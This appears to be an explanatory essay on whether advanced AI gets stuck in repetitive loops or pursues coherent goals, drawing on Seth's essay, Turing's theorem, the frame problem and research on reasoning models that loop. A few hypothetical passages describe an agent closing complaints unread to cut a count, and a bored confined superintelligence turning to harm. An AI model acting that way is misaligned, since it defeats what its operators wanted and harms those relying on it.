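# Would a sophisticated AI get stuck in useless loops or pursue coherent goals?

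## What the claim says and what its words mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take on multi-step jobs, such as writing and testing software or filling in forms on websites. People who study these systems disagree about how they will behave as they become more capable. Some expect them to get stuck repeating the same thoughts or actions and finish little. Others expect them to pursue goals steadily, and worry about which goals those will be. A stalled system wastes time and money, while one that competently pursues the wrong goal might do serious damage before anyone stops it.

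The claim that AI gets stuck in loops comes in three strengths:

- Any mind that works by computation must end in loops.
- Sophisticated AI systems probably will end in loops, and so will produce little of use.
- Current AI systems sometimes get stuck in loops.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth holds a version of the strongest claim. In *Why AI gets stuck in infinite loops*, an essay for Big Think, he argues that a basic limitation "may forever leave even the smartest AI vulnerable to infinite loops". This is much weaker than saying that such an AI "must" get stuck, since a system can be vulnerable to loops without ever entering one.

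The claim about what sophisticated systems probably will do is harder to attribute to anyone. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collected several dozen objections to worrying about advanced AI. The closest to this claim is that the real threat is AI "being too dumb and making mistakes", which need not involve loops. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, offer a narrower conjecture that however large a model is, some problems may be hard enough to make it loop. Their experiments also support the weakest claim. When they removed all randomness from its choice of words, one small model repeated itself endlessly in 30% of its answers to competition mathematics problems.

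Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, proposed a related but distinct view in a 2023 blog post, that the more intelligent a system is, the less its behaviour fits any single goal. By contrast, Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that self-improving systems will tend to clarify their goals and act on them consistently. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) that an agent which avoids defeating its own purposes must look from outside as if it had one consistent set of preferences.

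### Loops and useful repetition

Repetition alone does not make a loop unproductive. A program that checks a mailbox every minute mostly finds nothing, but its job is to look for new mail, which can arrive between checks. An AI agent (a model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result before choosing the next) might submit a form to a website that rejects it because the date is in the wrong format. If the agent then resubmits the same form every minute, the loop is unproductive, because neither the form nor the website's rule has changed and every attempt will fail.

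An unproductive loop is a return to the same states, statements or actions without getting closer to finishing the task. The activity log alone may not show whether one has occurred. If the website had been down for maintenance, resending the form every minute would have been a sensible way to wait. An agent that reads the error message, corrects the date and resubmits the form also repeats a cycle of actions, but it starts the second round from a better position. Most programming, proof-writing and scientific work consists of this kind of useful iteration.

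The phrase in Seth's title, "infinite loop", means a process that would never stop by itself, whether or not it is useful. The mailbox program is an infinite loop by design and does no harm. If the form-filling agent gave up after fifty attempts, its loop would be finite but still useless.

### How a language model produces text

Most current agents run on language models. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Ordinary software then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this for each token of the answer. The basic procedure never erases anything, so a false start or a repeated sentence stays in the text and influences everything after it.

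A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The network gives each token a score, z, and the probability of picking that token is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the highest-scoring tokens. At zero the software always picks the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding.

A simplified example shows how temperature affects looping. Suppose that halfway through a mathematics problem, a model can either restate a fact, with probability 0.6 at temperature 1, or take the next step, with probability 0.4, and that each restatement brings it back to the same choice with the same probabilities. At temperature 1, the chance that it restates the fact ten times in a row is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. At temperature 0.5, the odds change from 0.6:0.4 to 0.36:0.16, so restating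 is about 69% likely each time and ten in a row is about 2.5% likely. At temperature zero, the model restates the fact forever. In a real model the probabilities shift as the text grows, so these numbers are only illustrative, but looping does depend on temperature. Pipis and colleagues report that most providers of reasoning models recommend a temperature high enough to avoid looping.

A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write a long chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning text, before it answers. The extra text gives the model more rounds of computation, which improves its results on hard problems. In its chain of thought, the model also often goes back to check a result, drop an approach or start again. Pipis and colleagues call these cyclic actions and contrast them with actions that make progress. A cyclic action is often the right one, but the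 model gets stuck in a loop if it takes that action every time it faces the same choice.

Apart from what it learned in training, the model can use only what fits in its context window, the stretch of earlier text it can take into account when it produces the next token. On a long task, the text may outgrow the window. If the record of a failed attempt drops out, the model may make the same attempt again, because nothing in its input shows that it already failed.

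### How a harness turns a model into an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. To make it act, developers connect it to ordinary software called a harness. The harness sends the model a description of the task and the available tools. The model writes text that names an action, such as a command to run on a computer. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

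Every agent is therefore a loop in the programmer's sense, including agents that work perfectly. The harness also lets developers intervene in ways the bare model doesn't. It can keep notes outside the context window and feed them back in, and it can stop the run or change the prompt if the last few actions are identical. The same model may therefore get stuck repeating itself in one harness and recover in another, so a loop rate measured on a model alone only partly predicts how an agent built on it will behave.

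### Three senses of coherence

The opposite of getting stuck is often described as "coherence", but the word covers at least three properties that need separate names.

*Goal coherence* is the degree to which a system's choices can be read as serving one stable set of aims. When Sohl-Dickstein asked people to rank animals, organisations and AI models by coherence, he described it as how well an entity's behaviour could be explained as trying to optimise "a single fixed utility function", meaning one unchanging rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are. Coherence in this sense is a property of outward behaviour, and *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* states that an agent can fit such a rule without representing any scores internally.

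*Staying on task* means continuing to make progress on one assignment over many steps, whatever the system's deeper aims. A system can do this very well with little goal coherence across assignments. For example, an agent might spend one week building a company's website and the next helping a rival take that company's customers. It could finish both jobs even if its only stable aim across the two weeks was little more than "follow the current instructions".

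*Error incoherence* concerns only the mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same question to a model many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much individual answers vary around that average. Error incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, with both summed over a set of questions. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where the mistakes have no consistent direction.

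Suppose a question has four options, the right one is A, and error is measured by squared distance (one of several measures that the researchers tried, with similar results). A model that answers B every time has an error of 2, all of it bias squared, so its error incoherence is 0. A model that answers A 60% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over B, C and D has an error of 0.8, of which about 0.21 is bias squared and 0.59 is variance, so its error incoherence is about 0.73. The second model is right far more often but scores as far more incoherent, so a high value does not mean that a model is bad at the task.

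A low error incoherence also doesn't show that a model has a goal. Hägele and colleagues describe bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and some of it may be, but a model that has learned a false fact will also give the same wrong answer thirty times out of thirty. Even a model stuck in a loop can get a perfect score of 0. At temperature zero, an identical prompt should produce identical text, so a model that falls into a useless loop on a prompt will do so on every attempt.

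These properties need not occur together. Seth describes an automatic jet bridge at Madrid airport that kept approaching his plane and withdrawing until a worker stepped in. The machine was looping, but its aim, so far as it had one, was always to reach the door. Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, the same question about disconnection, and its responses differed nearly every time. Responses can vary in this way without any looping, since each one can run from beginning to end without repeating a line.

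An agent can work steadily towards an aim that nobody intended. For example, an agent told to reduce the number of open customer complaints might close thousands in a night, one after another, without reading them. Its choices fit a single aim very well, and it would do the same if the company ran it again, so its error would be nearly all bias. The agent is making excellent progress at reducing the number of open complaints, though someone watching only the repeated clicks might call this a loop. The problem is that this number doesn't capture what the company wanted.

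### What would count as evidence

The weakest claim, that current systems sometimes get stuck, needs only one well-documented case, and there are many. It is less clear how often this happens, under what conditions and with what consequences. A high rate for a small model at temperature zero may be a poor guide to a commercial product that runs a larger model at a higher temperature, in a harness that detects repeats. The rate also depends on how looping is defined. Pipis and colleagues counted a response as looping if some run of 30 consecutive units of text appeared in it at least 20 times. This rule catches verbatim repetition but can miss an agent that repeats the same failed attempt in different words.

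No number of observed loops could establish the strongest claim, because the next design might be free of them. A defender needs an argument from the nature of computation that covers every possible system, including systems with timers, random choices and a human to call for help. The claim has to concern whether a system can notice that it is stuck and find a way out in situations no designer foresaw, because stopping alone can be guaranteed by a harness that halts after 100 steps. Systems that reliably notice and escape would be evidence against the claim. A defender could still reply that the situation that would trap them has yet to turn up, but that reply gets weaker as the systems are tried in more varied situations.

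The claim that sophisticated systems *probably* will get stuck is a forecast, so trends are the most direct evidence for or against it. The claim would gain support if loop rates held steady or rose as models became more capable, on equally difficult tasks and after developers had applied the simple remedies. Falling rates would weaken it, if agents were also finishing longer and longer jobs. Pipis and colleagues report mixed results: larger models loop less, but most models loop more on harder problems. The answer may therefore depend partly on whether people give these systems harder work faster than the systems improve.

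Evidence about coherence is less relevant to this forecast than it might seem. Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors become more random the longer they reason, but random error doesn't measure how often models get stuck in loops. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, concluded in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) that such arguments suggest some pressure towards coherence but don't imply that advanced systems must be coherent. A system with perfectly coherent goals could still get stuck as the jet bridge did, so refuting the forecast requires looking at what advanced systems finish.

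## Whether the limits of computation force a machine into endless loops

Seth's argument in his essay for Big Think, that computation may always leave AI vulnerable to endless loops, has five steps:

- A smarter version of the Madrid jet bridge would monitor its own performance and notice when it was failing. The monitor could fail too, so it would need a second monitor, and so on. Only an infinite stack of monitors would be safe.
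- Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always tell whether another algorithm will stop or run forever.
- A machine that acts in the world has to know which facts to ignore. The list of irrelevant facts may have no end, so the machine could go on sorting them forever. This is a version of what philosophers call the frame problem.
- Computation takes no account of physical time. An algorithm remains the same algorithm whether a microsecond or a million years passes between two of its steps.
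- Animals have to keep themselves alive from moment to moment. This constant pressure tells them what is relevant and pushes them out of loops.

Seth hypothesizes that fully escaping loops in an open-ended world requires the capabilities of a conscious mind. He also argued in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. If he is right on both counts, no program on an ordinary computer will ever match people at every cognitive task. Of the five steps, only Turing's theorem has a mathematical proof, so it is the best place to start.

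### What Turing's theorem rules out

Suppose someone wrote a program, H, that takes the text of any program and an input for it, and always reports correctly whether that program would halt or run forever on that input. A programmer could then use H inside another program, D. D takes the text of a program, P, and uses H to check whether P would halt when given its own text as input. D then loops forever if H reports that P would halt, and halts if H reports that P would run forever.

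When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H outputs "halts" and halts if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong in both cases, so no H can be right about every program.

The theorem rules out a single method that correctly determines, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt. It doesn't show that any particular machine will loop. A program that only prints one word, for example, always halts. Programmers can also restrict themselves to programs that provably halt, for instance by fixing in advance how many times each loop may run.

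Seth illustrates the theorem with a robot told to keep moving until it sees a red object. The robot might well run forever, but only because nobody knows whether a red object is ahead. A person with the same instructions and view would have the same problem.

A method can also determine whether many programs halt and answer "unknown" for the rest. Verification tools have worked this way for years, and language models can now do it too. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 2,328 programs from a 2025 competition for such tools. The scoring penalises overconfidence. A model earned two points for correctly recognising that a program always halts and nothing for "unknown", but lost 32 for declaring that a program halts when it can run forever. Each model answered ten times per program, and the result counted as "unknown" unless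 the answers agreed. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, scored 3,520 and 3,448, which would have placed them second and third in the competition.

The models were much worse at proving their answers. When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program could run forever, a checking tool accepted its proof only 41% of the time. Scores also fell as programs got longer. The competition's programs resemble naturally occurring code more than deliberate traps, so someone could presumably design a program to defeat the models, much as D defeats H. But an AI system at work rarely has to analyse a program designed to make it fail.

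Finally, the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from stopping a program without knowing whether it would halt. The competition's organisers do this to the verification tools themselves, which get 15 minutes of processor time per program. As *CWM* (2025), a paper on a language model for code, points out, no finite run can reveal that a program would never halt. The organisers therefore never learn whether a tool they cut off would have finished a minute later, but the time limit still keeps them from waiting forever.

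### Whether humans are exempt

As far as anyone knows, people can't solve the halting problem in general either. A programmer can easily write a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Whether it halts depends on a question Christian Goldbach raised in 1742, which mathematicians worked on for more than 250 years without settling.

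The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no fixed set of formal rules can prove, and that their thinking therefore can't be computation. Critics reply that the argument works only if mathematicians can be certain that their own reasoning never leads to a contradiction, and people who make mistakes have little reason to be certain of that. Seth's argument doesn't depend on Penrose's. He claims that people can escape from loops, which is different from knowing in advance which programs will halt. A person who gives up looking for a red object has decided that the search has gone on long enough, without proving that none would ever appear. A machine with a timer can stop on the same basis.

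### Why a finite machine must halt or repeat

Turing's theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. Real computers have limited memory, and a different argument applies to them. Suppose a system has finitely many possible states, receives no new input, and always moves from a given state to the same next state. Then it must either halt or return to an earlier state. Once it returns, it will repeat the same sequence forever.

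Language models fit this description when the temperature is zero. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, treat each possible content of the context window as a state. Producing a token moves the model to another state, and when the window is full, the oldest token drops out to make room. Their smallest example has a vocabulary of two words, 0 and 1, and a window of three tokens, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible full contexts. Suppose that the model always produces 0 if the three digits in the window have an even sum and 1 if the sum is odd. Starting from 001, it passes through these contexts:

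001 → 011 → 110 → 100 → 001

After four steps it returns to its starting context, so it will write 0011 over and over. From 010, it alternates between 010 and 101. From 000 or 111, it stays there. A different rule might take longer to repeat, but any rule must return to an earlier context by the eighth step, because there are only eight contexts.

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and a window of 100,000 tokens, which is closer to modern scale, has 100,000 to the power of 100,000, or 10^500,000, possible full contexts. A machine that had produced a trillion tokens every second since the Big Bang would have visited fewer than 10^30 of them. The model must eventually repeat itself, but this could take so long that the guarantee has no practical consequences.

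The bound doesn't explain the loops that occur, either. If each context led to a randomly chosen next one, a model of this size would typically write about 10^250,000 tokens before returning to an earlier context. (This is roughly the square root of the number of contexts, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday.) Some models repeat themselves within a single answer, far sooner than their finite number of states would make them, so the cause must be the probabilities they have learned.

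The finite-state argument and Turing's theorem can't both be used against the same machine, because inevitable repetition requires limited memory and an unsolvable halting problem requires unlimited memory. A slightly larger computer can detect every exact loop in a finite, deterministic machine by running two copies of it, one at twice the speed of the other. If the machine has entered a loop, the two copies will eventually be in the same state at the same time. This happens quickly if the loop is short and starts early.

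### What randomness and new input change

At any temperature above zero, every token has some chance of coming next, so the model will eventually leave any loop. Zekri and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the share of time a model spends in each context settles into a pattern that doesn't depend on the prompt. Their toy model with the two-word vocabulary reached this pattern after about 30 steps at temperature 2 and about 300 at temperature 1, but had not reached it after a million steps at temperature 0.2.

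In practice, software often discards unlikely tokens before choosing the next one, which can make a loop impossible to leave. Sultan and colleagues used a setting that keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of about 95%. If a model gives 97% to the next word of a sentence it has been repeating, this setting discards every other word. Randomness also doesn't guarantee progress. A model that moved randomly between contexts would never stay in a loop for long, but it would rarely finish anything.

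New input makes a bigger difference, because the next state then depends on the world as well as on the machine. An agent gets such input whenever it runs a command and reads the result. But this only helps if the input changes and the machine responds to the change. The jet bridge presumably had sensors, but the plane was standing still, so each approach may have produced much the same readings until the worker stepped in and supplied new input.

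### Monitors, timers and restarts

A timer can stop a program without understanding it. It counts down from, say, 1,800 seconds and cuts the power at zero, whatever the program is doing. The countdown ends after a known number of steps, so it needs no second timer to make sure that it finishes. This avoids Seth's regress of monitors, which depends on each monitor having to understand what it is watching and therefore being able to fail as the original system did. Engineers have long used separate timer circuits, called watchdog timers, to restart a computer that stops sending a regular signal.

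A timer's hardware can break, but if two independent timers each fail on one run in 10,000, both will fail on only one run in 100 million. A designer can make the risk as small as the job requires with a few timers and doesn't need an infinite stack of them.

Seth could fairly reply that stopping solves only part of the problem, since a jet bridge that switches itself off after thirty minutes still leaves the passengers on the plane. The simplest next step is to restart, but whether that helps depends on why the run failed.

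Suppose a run succeeds in 10 minutes with probability 0.8, and otherwise loops until a timer stops it at 30 minutes. If each restart is independent of the last, the expected time to success, E, satisfies

E = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (30 + E)

which gives E = 17.5 minutes. The chance of three failures in a row is only 0.8%. Setting the timer just above 10 minutes would reduce the expected time to about 12.5 minutes, but setting it at 9 minutes would stop every run before it could succeed.

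Restarting never helps if the same obstacle recurs every time. The operator often can't tell at first whether an obstacle is permanent, but each failure makes it more likely. Suppose that 10% of tasks contain a permanent obstacle, and that on the other 90% each run fails independently with probability 1/9. The first run succeeds 80% of the time. After one failure, the chance that the task contains a permanent obstacle is 50%. After two, it is 90%. One restart is therefore a reasonable bet, but after a second failure the system should usually try a different approach or call a person.

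A machine can follow this rule without being conscious or knowing why it failed. Some developers also give their agents detectors for repeated actions, which can end a loop before the timer does. But neither a timer nor a detector can supply the different approach.

### The frame problem

To find a different approach, a system has to work out which facts about its situation matter. This raises the frame problem, which the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 as a difficulty in logic. They wanted machines to reason from explicit rules about what each action changes. One rule might be that painting a box makes it red, and another that pushing the box moves it into the next room. If the machine paints the box and then pushes it, the two rules don't imply that the box is still red, because neither specifies that pushing leaves the colour unchanged.

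The programmer has to add that rule, and a similar one for nearly every combination of an action and a property. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, the program could need almost 100,000 rules stating that nothing changes. Logicians later found compact ways to express the assumption that things stay as they are unless an action changes them, which solved much of the original problem.

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the problem a broader form with a story about a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too, and the robot hasn't considered that the bomb would come along. Its designers then build a robot that works out the consequences of its actions before it acts. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon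 won't change the colour of the walls. So the designers build another that can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. The bomb goes off while it is busy listing the thousands of consequences it should ignore.

The robots that think for too long are stalled, but they aren't returning to an earlier state, since each deduction is new. A time limit on thinking would at least have made them act, but it wouldn't have solved the hard part, which is getting them to think about the bomb first.

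A language model carries out a limited amount of computation to produce each token, and the weights it learned in training determine how much each part of the text affects the result. It doesn't work through a list of rules in this way, or have to process the colour of the walls as a separate item and then rule it out. Training has replaced the endless sorting with a quick guess about what is relevant, and a model that has learned from many stories about bombs will very probably mention the one on the wagon.

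The guess can be wrong, especially in situations unlike the training text, and a model can't use a fact that is missing from both its training and its context. Reasoning models also have a version of the robots' problem, because they have to judge when further checking is no longer worthwhile. Some models judge this badly, but the frame problem doesn't show that every computer must.

Seth mentions the cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan, who proposed about twenty years ago that consciousness helps to solve or sidestep the frame problem. Shanahan drew on global workspace theory, in which many specialised processes run in parallel and compete to make their results available to all the others. But engineers can build this arrangement in software, so if Shanahan is right, there is reason to think that algorithms could deal with the frame problem.

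### Living in physical time

Seth calls the relation to physical time the key reason algorithms can get stuck while intelligent animals almost never do. He is right that an algorithm, as a mathematical object, has no duration, but the machines that might get stuck are physical. Operating systems use a hardware clock to interrupt running programs many times a second, and a program can read the time and change what it is doing as a deadline approaches. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery runs low is also responding to a need to keep itself going.

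Seth might object that a battery gauge is a single signal that a designer thought of in advance, while an animal's need to survive shapes everything it perceives and does. This may be an advantage, and may explain why animals cope so well with surprises. But he gives no proof that a computer couldn't have something similar, and he doubts that even computers with a richer relation to time would escape loops entirely.

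Living things can also get stuck in loops. Army ants that lose their trail sometimes follow one another in a circle until they die of exhaustion. Seth concedes that people can get into loops too. His examples are perseveration (continuing an action after it has stopped being useful) in people with frontal lobe damage, obsessive-compulsive disorder, repetitive actions in severe autism and Tourette's syndrome, and self-destructive addiction. The essay's full title, given in Freethink's reprint as *Why AI gets stuck in infinite loops — but conscious minds don't*, is therefore stronger than its text.

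He adds that these human loops aren't infinite. A computer's loop isn't infinite either, because, as he also notes, the power will run out.

Seth thinks the examples support his argument, since they involve disturbances of normal brain function. But people with these conditions are alive, conscious and as embedded in physical time as anyone else, so those properties can't be enough to get someone out of a loop. In a common test for frontal-lobe damage, the patient sorts cards by a rule he has to infer from the examiner's verdicts of "right" and "wrong". When the examiner changes the rule without warning, many patients go on sorting by the old one despite repeatedly being told they are wrong. A particular mechanism for changing course in response to feedback seems to have stopped working. That is some evidence that getting unstuck depends on such a mechanism, but it leaves open whether a computer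 could have one.

### Boredom as a way out of loops

Boredom may be part of what gets healthy people unstuck. In Scientific American's *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?*, University of Louisville philosopher Andreas Elpidorou describes it as both an alarm that a situation doesn't meet an agent's expectations for engagement and a push to do something else. Without boredom, he argues, a learning agent could stay stuck in an unsatisfactory situation, perhaps learning the same fact repeatedly or sitting idle without a plan.

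Elpidorou defines boredom by what it does, so a machine would count as bored if it had a signal that it was stuck and a drive to try something else. Someone who thinks boredom has to be felt would disagree, but the signal and drive would work as a way out of loops whether or not the machine felt anything. Seth, however, ties the most flexible kinds of escape to consciousness, so on his view those would require more than a signal and a drive.

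A programmer can build a crude form of boredom by giving an agent a bonus for visiting a state and shrinking the bonus with each visit. If the bonus on the nth visit is 1/√n, the hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first, so the agent has a growing incentive to go elsewhere. Unlike a timer, this steers the agent towards states it hasn't visited.

An agent that seeks novelty may also get stuck in front of a television showing random static, because every frame is new and its reward for novelty never runs out. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. An agent that gets bored too easily will abandon jobs that require patience, such as watching a mailbox that is usually empty.

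Elpidorou worries more about what a bored machine would do instead. He writes that people have set forests on fire and stolen a tank out of boredom, and that a superintelligent AI in confinement might also turn to something harmful if it had too little to do. He offers this as a possibility and has no cases from real machines. An agent that responds to boredom only by choosing another method from an approved list would pose little of this danger. It would also have fewer ways out of a loop, so designers have to weigh the benefit of letting an agent search freely for alternatives against the risk that it finds a harmful one.

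## How language models come to repeat themselves while reasoning

Language models repeated themselves long before they could reason at length. In 2020, Ari Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to "neural text degeneration", the tendency of models such as GPT-2 to produce bland and repetitive text when the software kept picking the most probable words. Researchers tried several remedies, including unlikelihood training, which teaches a model to give repeated text a lower probability. Another remedy, the repetition penalty, doesn't change the model but lowers the score of any token that has already appeared.

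Huayang Li and colleagues found in 2023 that models repeated themselves more when their training text contained more repetition. According to Pipis and colleagues, loops became less severe as developers improved this text and built larger models, but returned with reasoning models. These models learn from long chains of thought full of restating, checking and backtracking.

### How often reasoning models loop

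Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They sampled 20 answers to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, capped each answer at 30,000 tokens, and used no repetition penalty.

They used a strict definition of looping, which required a 30-token sequence to appear at least 20 times. When they relaxed it to 10 tokens appearing 10 times, the measured looping rate for one large model, QwQ-32B, rose from 4% to 49%. But nearly all the extra cases they inspected were false positives, such as a solution that had good reason to repeat the same algebraic expression.

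All nine models looped at temperature zero, though at very different rates. Several were made by distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on text written by a stronger "teacher". Three of the students were versions of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), looped in 76% of its answers, the 7-billion-parameter version in 49%, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. In the OpenThinker3 family, the 1.5-billion-parameter student looped in 30% of its answers and the 7-billion-parameter student in 10%, while their teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%.

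Harder problems caused more loops in most models. Pipis and colleagues picked out the 20 easiest and 20 hardest problems for each model. The small OpenThinker3 student looped in 51% of its answers to the hard problems and 13% of its answers to the easy ones. But Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning models looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then wrote sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text" until they ran out of tokens, and they found the answer more often when the problem was easy.

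A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher does. Students loop more, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning. They describe two ways such errors can produce a loop.

### When the next step is hard to learn

Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher takes the next logical step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. Restating is easy to learn because the fact is already in the text, but the next step is harder because it depends on the problem. Suppose also that there are n possible next steps, each right for an equal share of the problems, and the student can't tell which step is right for a given problem.

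Training rewards the student for giving a high probability to whatever the teacher wrote. If the student gives restating a probability of q₀ and the possible next steps probabilities of q₁ to qₙ, training minimises the average loss

−p log q₀ − (1 − p) × (log q₁ + … + log qₙ)/n

where p is how often the teacher restates, here 0.3. Pipis and colleagues prove that the minimum is at q₀ = p, with every other probability equal to (1 − p)/n. In other words, a student that can't tell the problems apart does best by matching the overall frequency of each action.

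With five possible steps, each gets a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14. Restating the fact still gets 0.3, so greedy decoding restates it. If that brings the student back to the same choice, it will keep restating the fact forever. With two possible steps, each gets 0.35, so greedy decoding takes one of them, though it may be the wrong one. With three, each gets about 0.23, so the student loops.

The student and the teacher both give restating a probability of 0.3. The student loops because its uncertainty splits the remaining 0.7 among several options, each below 0.3, which leaves restating as the most probable. The teacher puts the whole 0.7 on a single step forward, so it would have moved forward every time.

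To check that real networks behave in this way, Pipis and colleagues trained a small one, with about 85 million parameters, on a path-finding puzzle. In the puzzle, a starting point leads to a junction, where five paths branch off to five endpoints. The network receives a list of the connections between numbered points, plus the start and the goal, and has to write out a walk from the start to the goal. The choice at the junction is the hard part, because the network has to identify the path that ends at the goal before taking a step along it. In the training walks, each move went towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3.

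At temperature zero, the network often went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of puzzles, while picking a path at random would have reached it in 20%. With shorter paths, the choice at the junction was easier to learn and the loops disappeared.

Smaller networks also looped more. At temperature zero, on a version of the short puzzle with more possible numbers for the points, a 12-layer network never returned from the junction to the start. A two-layer network did so about 10 times per puzzle on average, and a one-layer network about 53 times. A limited capacity to learn the hard step may therefore explain why smaller language models loop more.

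Something similar happened in a real model, the small OpenThinker3 student, on one of the AIME problems. In the problem, the letters A to L are sorted at random into six two-letter words, each in alphabetical order, and the words are then listed alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. The model counted the possible pairings correctly, but then restated over and over that each word consists of its two letters in order.

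Pipis and colleagues cut off the text just before the final loop and let both models continue from there at temperature zero. The student looped in all five of its attempts and the teacher in none. The researchers then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and asked GPT-5 to look for the insights needed to solve the problem. GPT-5 found at least one such insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations but in only one of the student's. This fits the explanation, although the evidence comes from a single problem and the researchers couldn't list all the steps the student might have confused.

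### When the same mistake comes back

Models can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the puzzle, each training walk took a random one of the five paths, followed it to the end, and went back to the start if that path was wrong. A network that learned this perfectly would give each path a probability of 0.2 every time it reached the junction.

The trained network came close, with errors of around 0.05, but the errors persisted over time. A path that had a slightly higher probability than the others on one visit to the junction usually still had the highest probability on the next. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, so the network kept taking the same wrong path. On average, it took its most-used path about 12 times per puzzle, and it solved only 44% of the puzzles.

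The network's second-ranked path also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding never takes the second-ranked option, so this suggests that the network was not simply copying its own last choice. Pipis and colleagues conclude that networks of this type have a built-in tendency to repeat their errors.

A similar pattern appeared when the small OpenThinker3 student tried to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The student made a mistake about the last digit and reached a contradiction. It restarted the analysis in response, but made the same mistake and reached the same contradiction several more times. Restarting didn't help because the student still tended to make the mistake. Starting from the first contradiction, the teacher found and fixed the error in all five attempts at temperature zero.

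### What raising the temperature does

Raising the temperature reduces both kinds of loop, since the student no longer always takes the most likely option. But it doesn't teach the student which step is right. In the proof example with five possible steps, the right step has only a 14% chance of being chosen at temperature 1, compared with 70% for the teacher. Raising the temperature without limit would only make all six options equally likely, giving the right step a one-in-six chance. If every other choice eventually leads back to the same point, the student at temperature 1 will need about seven visits on average to get past it, compared with about 1.4 for the teacher.

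In the puzzle experiments, temperature also worked much better against small but persistent errors than against a hard choice. In the version where the choice at the junction was hard and the training walks sometimes tried wrong paths, the network at temperature 1 wrote walks averaging 67 tokens, while a perfect learner would have needed 25. It solved 72% of the puzzles within its token limit, while a perfect learner would have solved nearly all of them. In the version with small but persistent errors, the network solved about 99% of the puzzles at every temperature above zero that the researchers tried, and at temperature 1 its walks were as short as those in its training data.

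Real reasoning models seem to have some errors of the larger kind. The OpenThinker3 students rarely looped at high temperatures, but they still wrote much longer answers than their teacher. On the problem about pairs of letters, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 increased the number of student continuations with a useful insight from 1 to 8 out of 50, compared with 32 for the teacher at a temperature of 1.

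### How a loop strengthens itself

A loop usually gets harder to leave the longer it lasts. In the two OpenThinker3 examples, the probability of the most likely next token rose towards 1 as the repetition continued. A model may learn this from ordinary text. Few documents repeat a sentence ten times in a row, but those that do are quite likely to repeat it again.

Pipis and colleagues tested this by replacing one in every thousand training walks with an endless loop between the start and the junction. The network behaved almost normally at first, but after several returns to the start, the probability of another climbed towards 1. At temperature 0.2, in the version without wrong turns, the average number of returns rose from about 6 to 34, and the share of puzzles solved fell from 20% to 10%.

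Repetitive text can also trap a stronger model. On the problem about eight-digit numbers, the small student eventually escaped its first loop but got stuck in another, listing the same sums of three digits. Pipis and colleagues then gave the teacher all the text up to that point. Although the teacher had easily escaped the earlier contradiction, it got stuck in the same loop as the student in all five attempts at temperature zero.

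In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) examined attention inside two models during loops. Attention is the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. Most of it went to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Once the recent tokens were all repeats, the models' output depended mainly on those repeats, which made another repeat more likely. The internal activity for a given word also became almost identical from one cycle to the next.

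Duan and colleagues found that models begin to repeat ideas before they repeat words. They took a model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text), averaged them over each sentence, and sorted the sentences into 200 groups by similarity. The model's sentences began cycling through the same few groups some time before it started copying them exactly. During that time the wording still varied, but many of the sentences were fresh starts such as "Wait, let me think differently."

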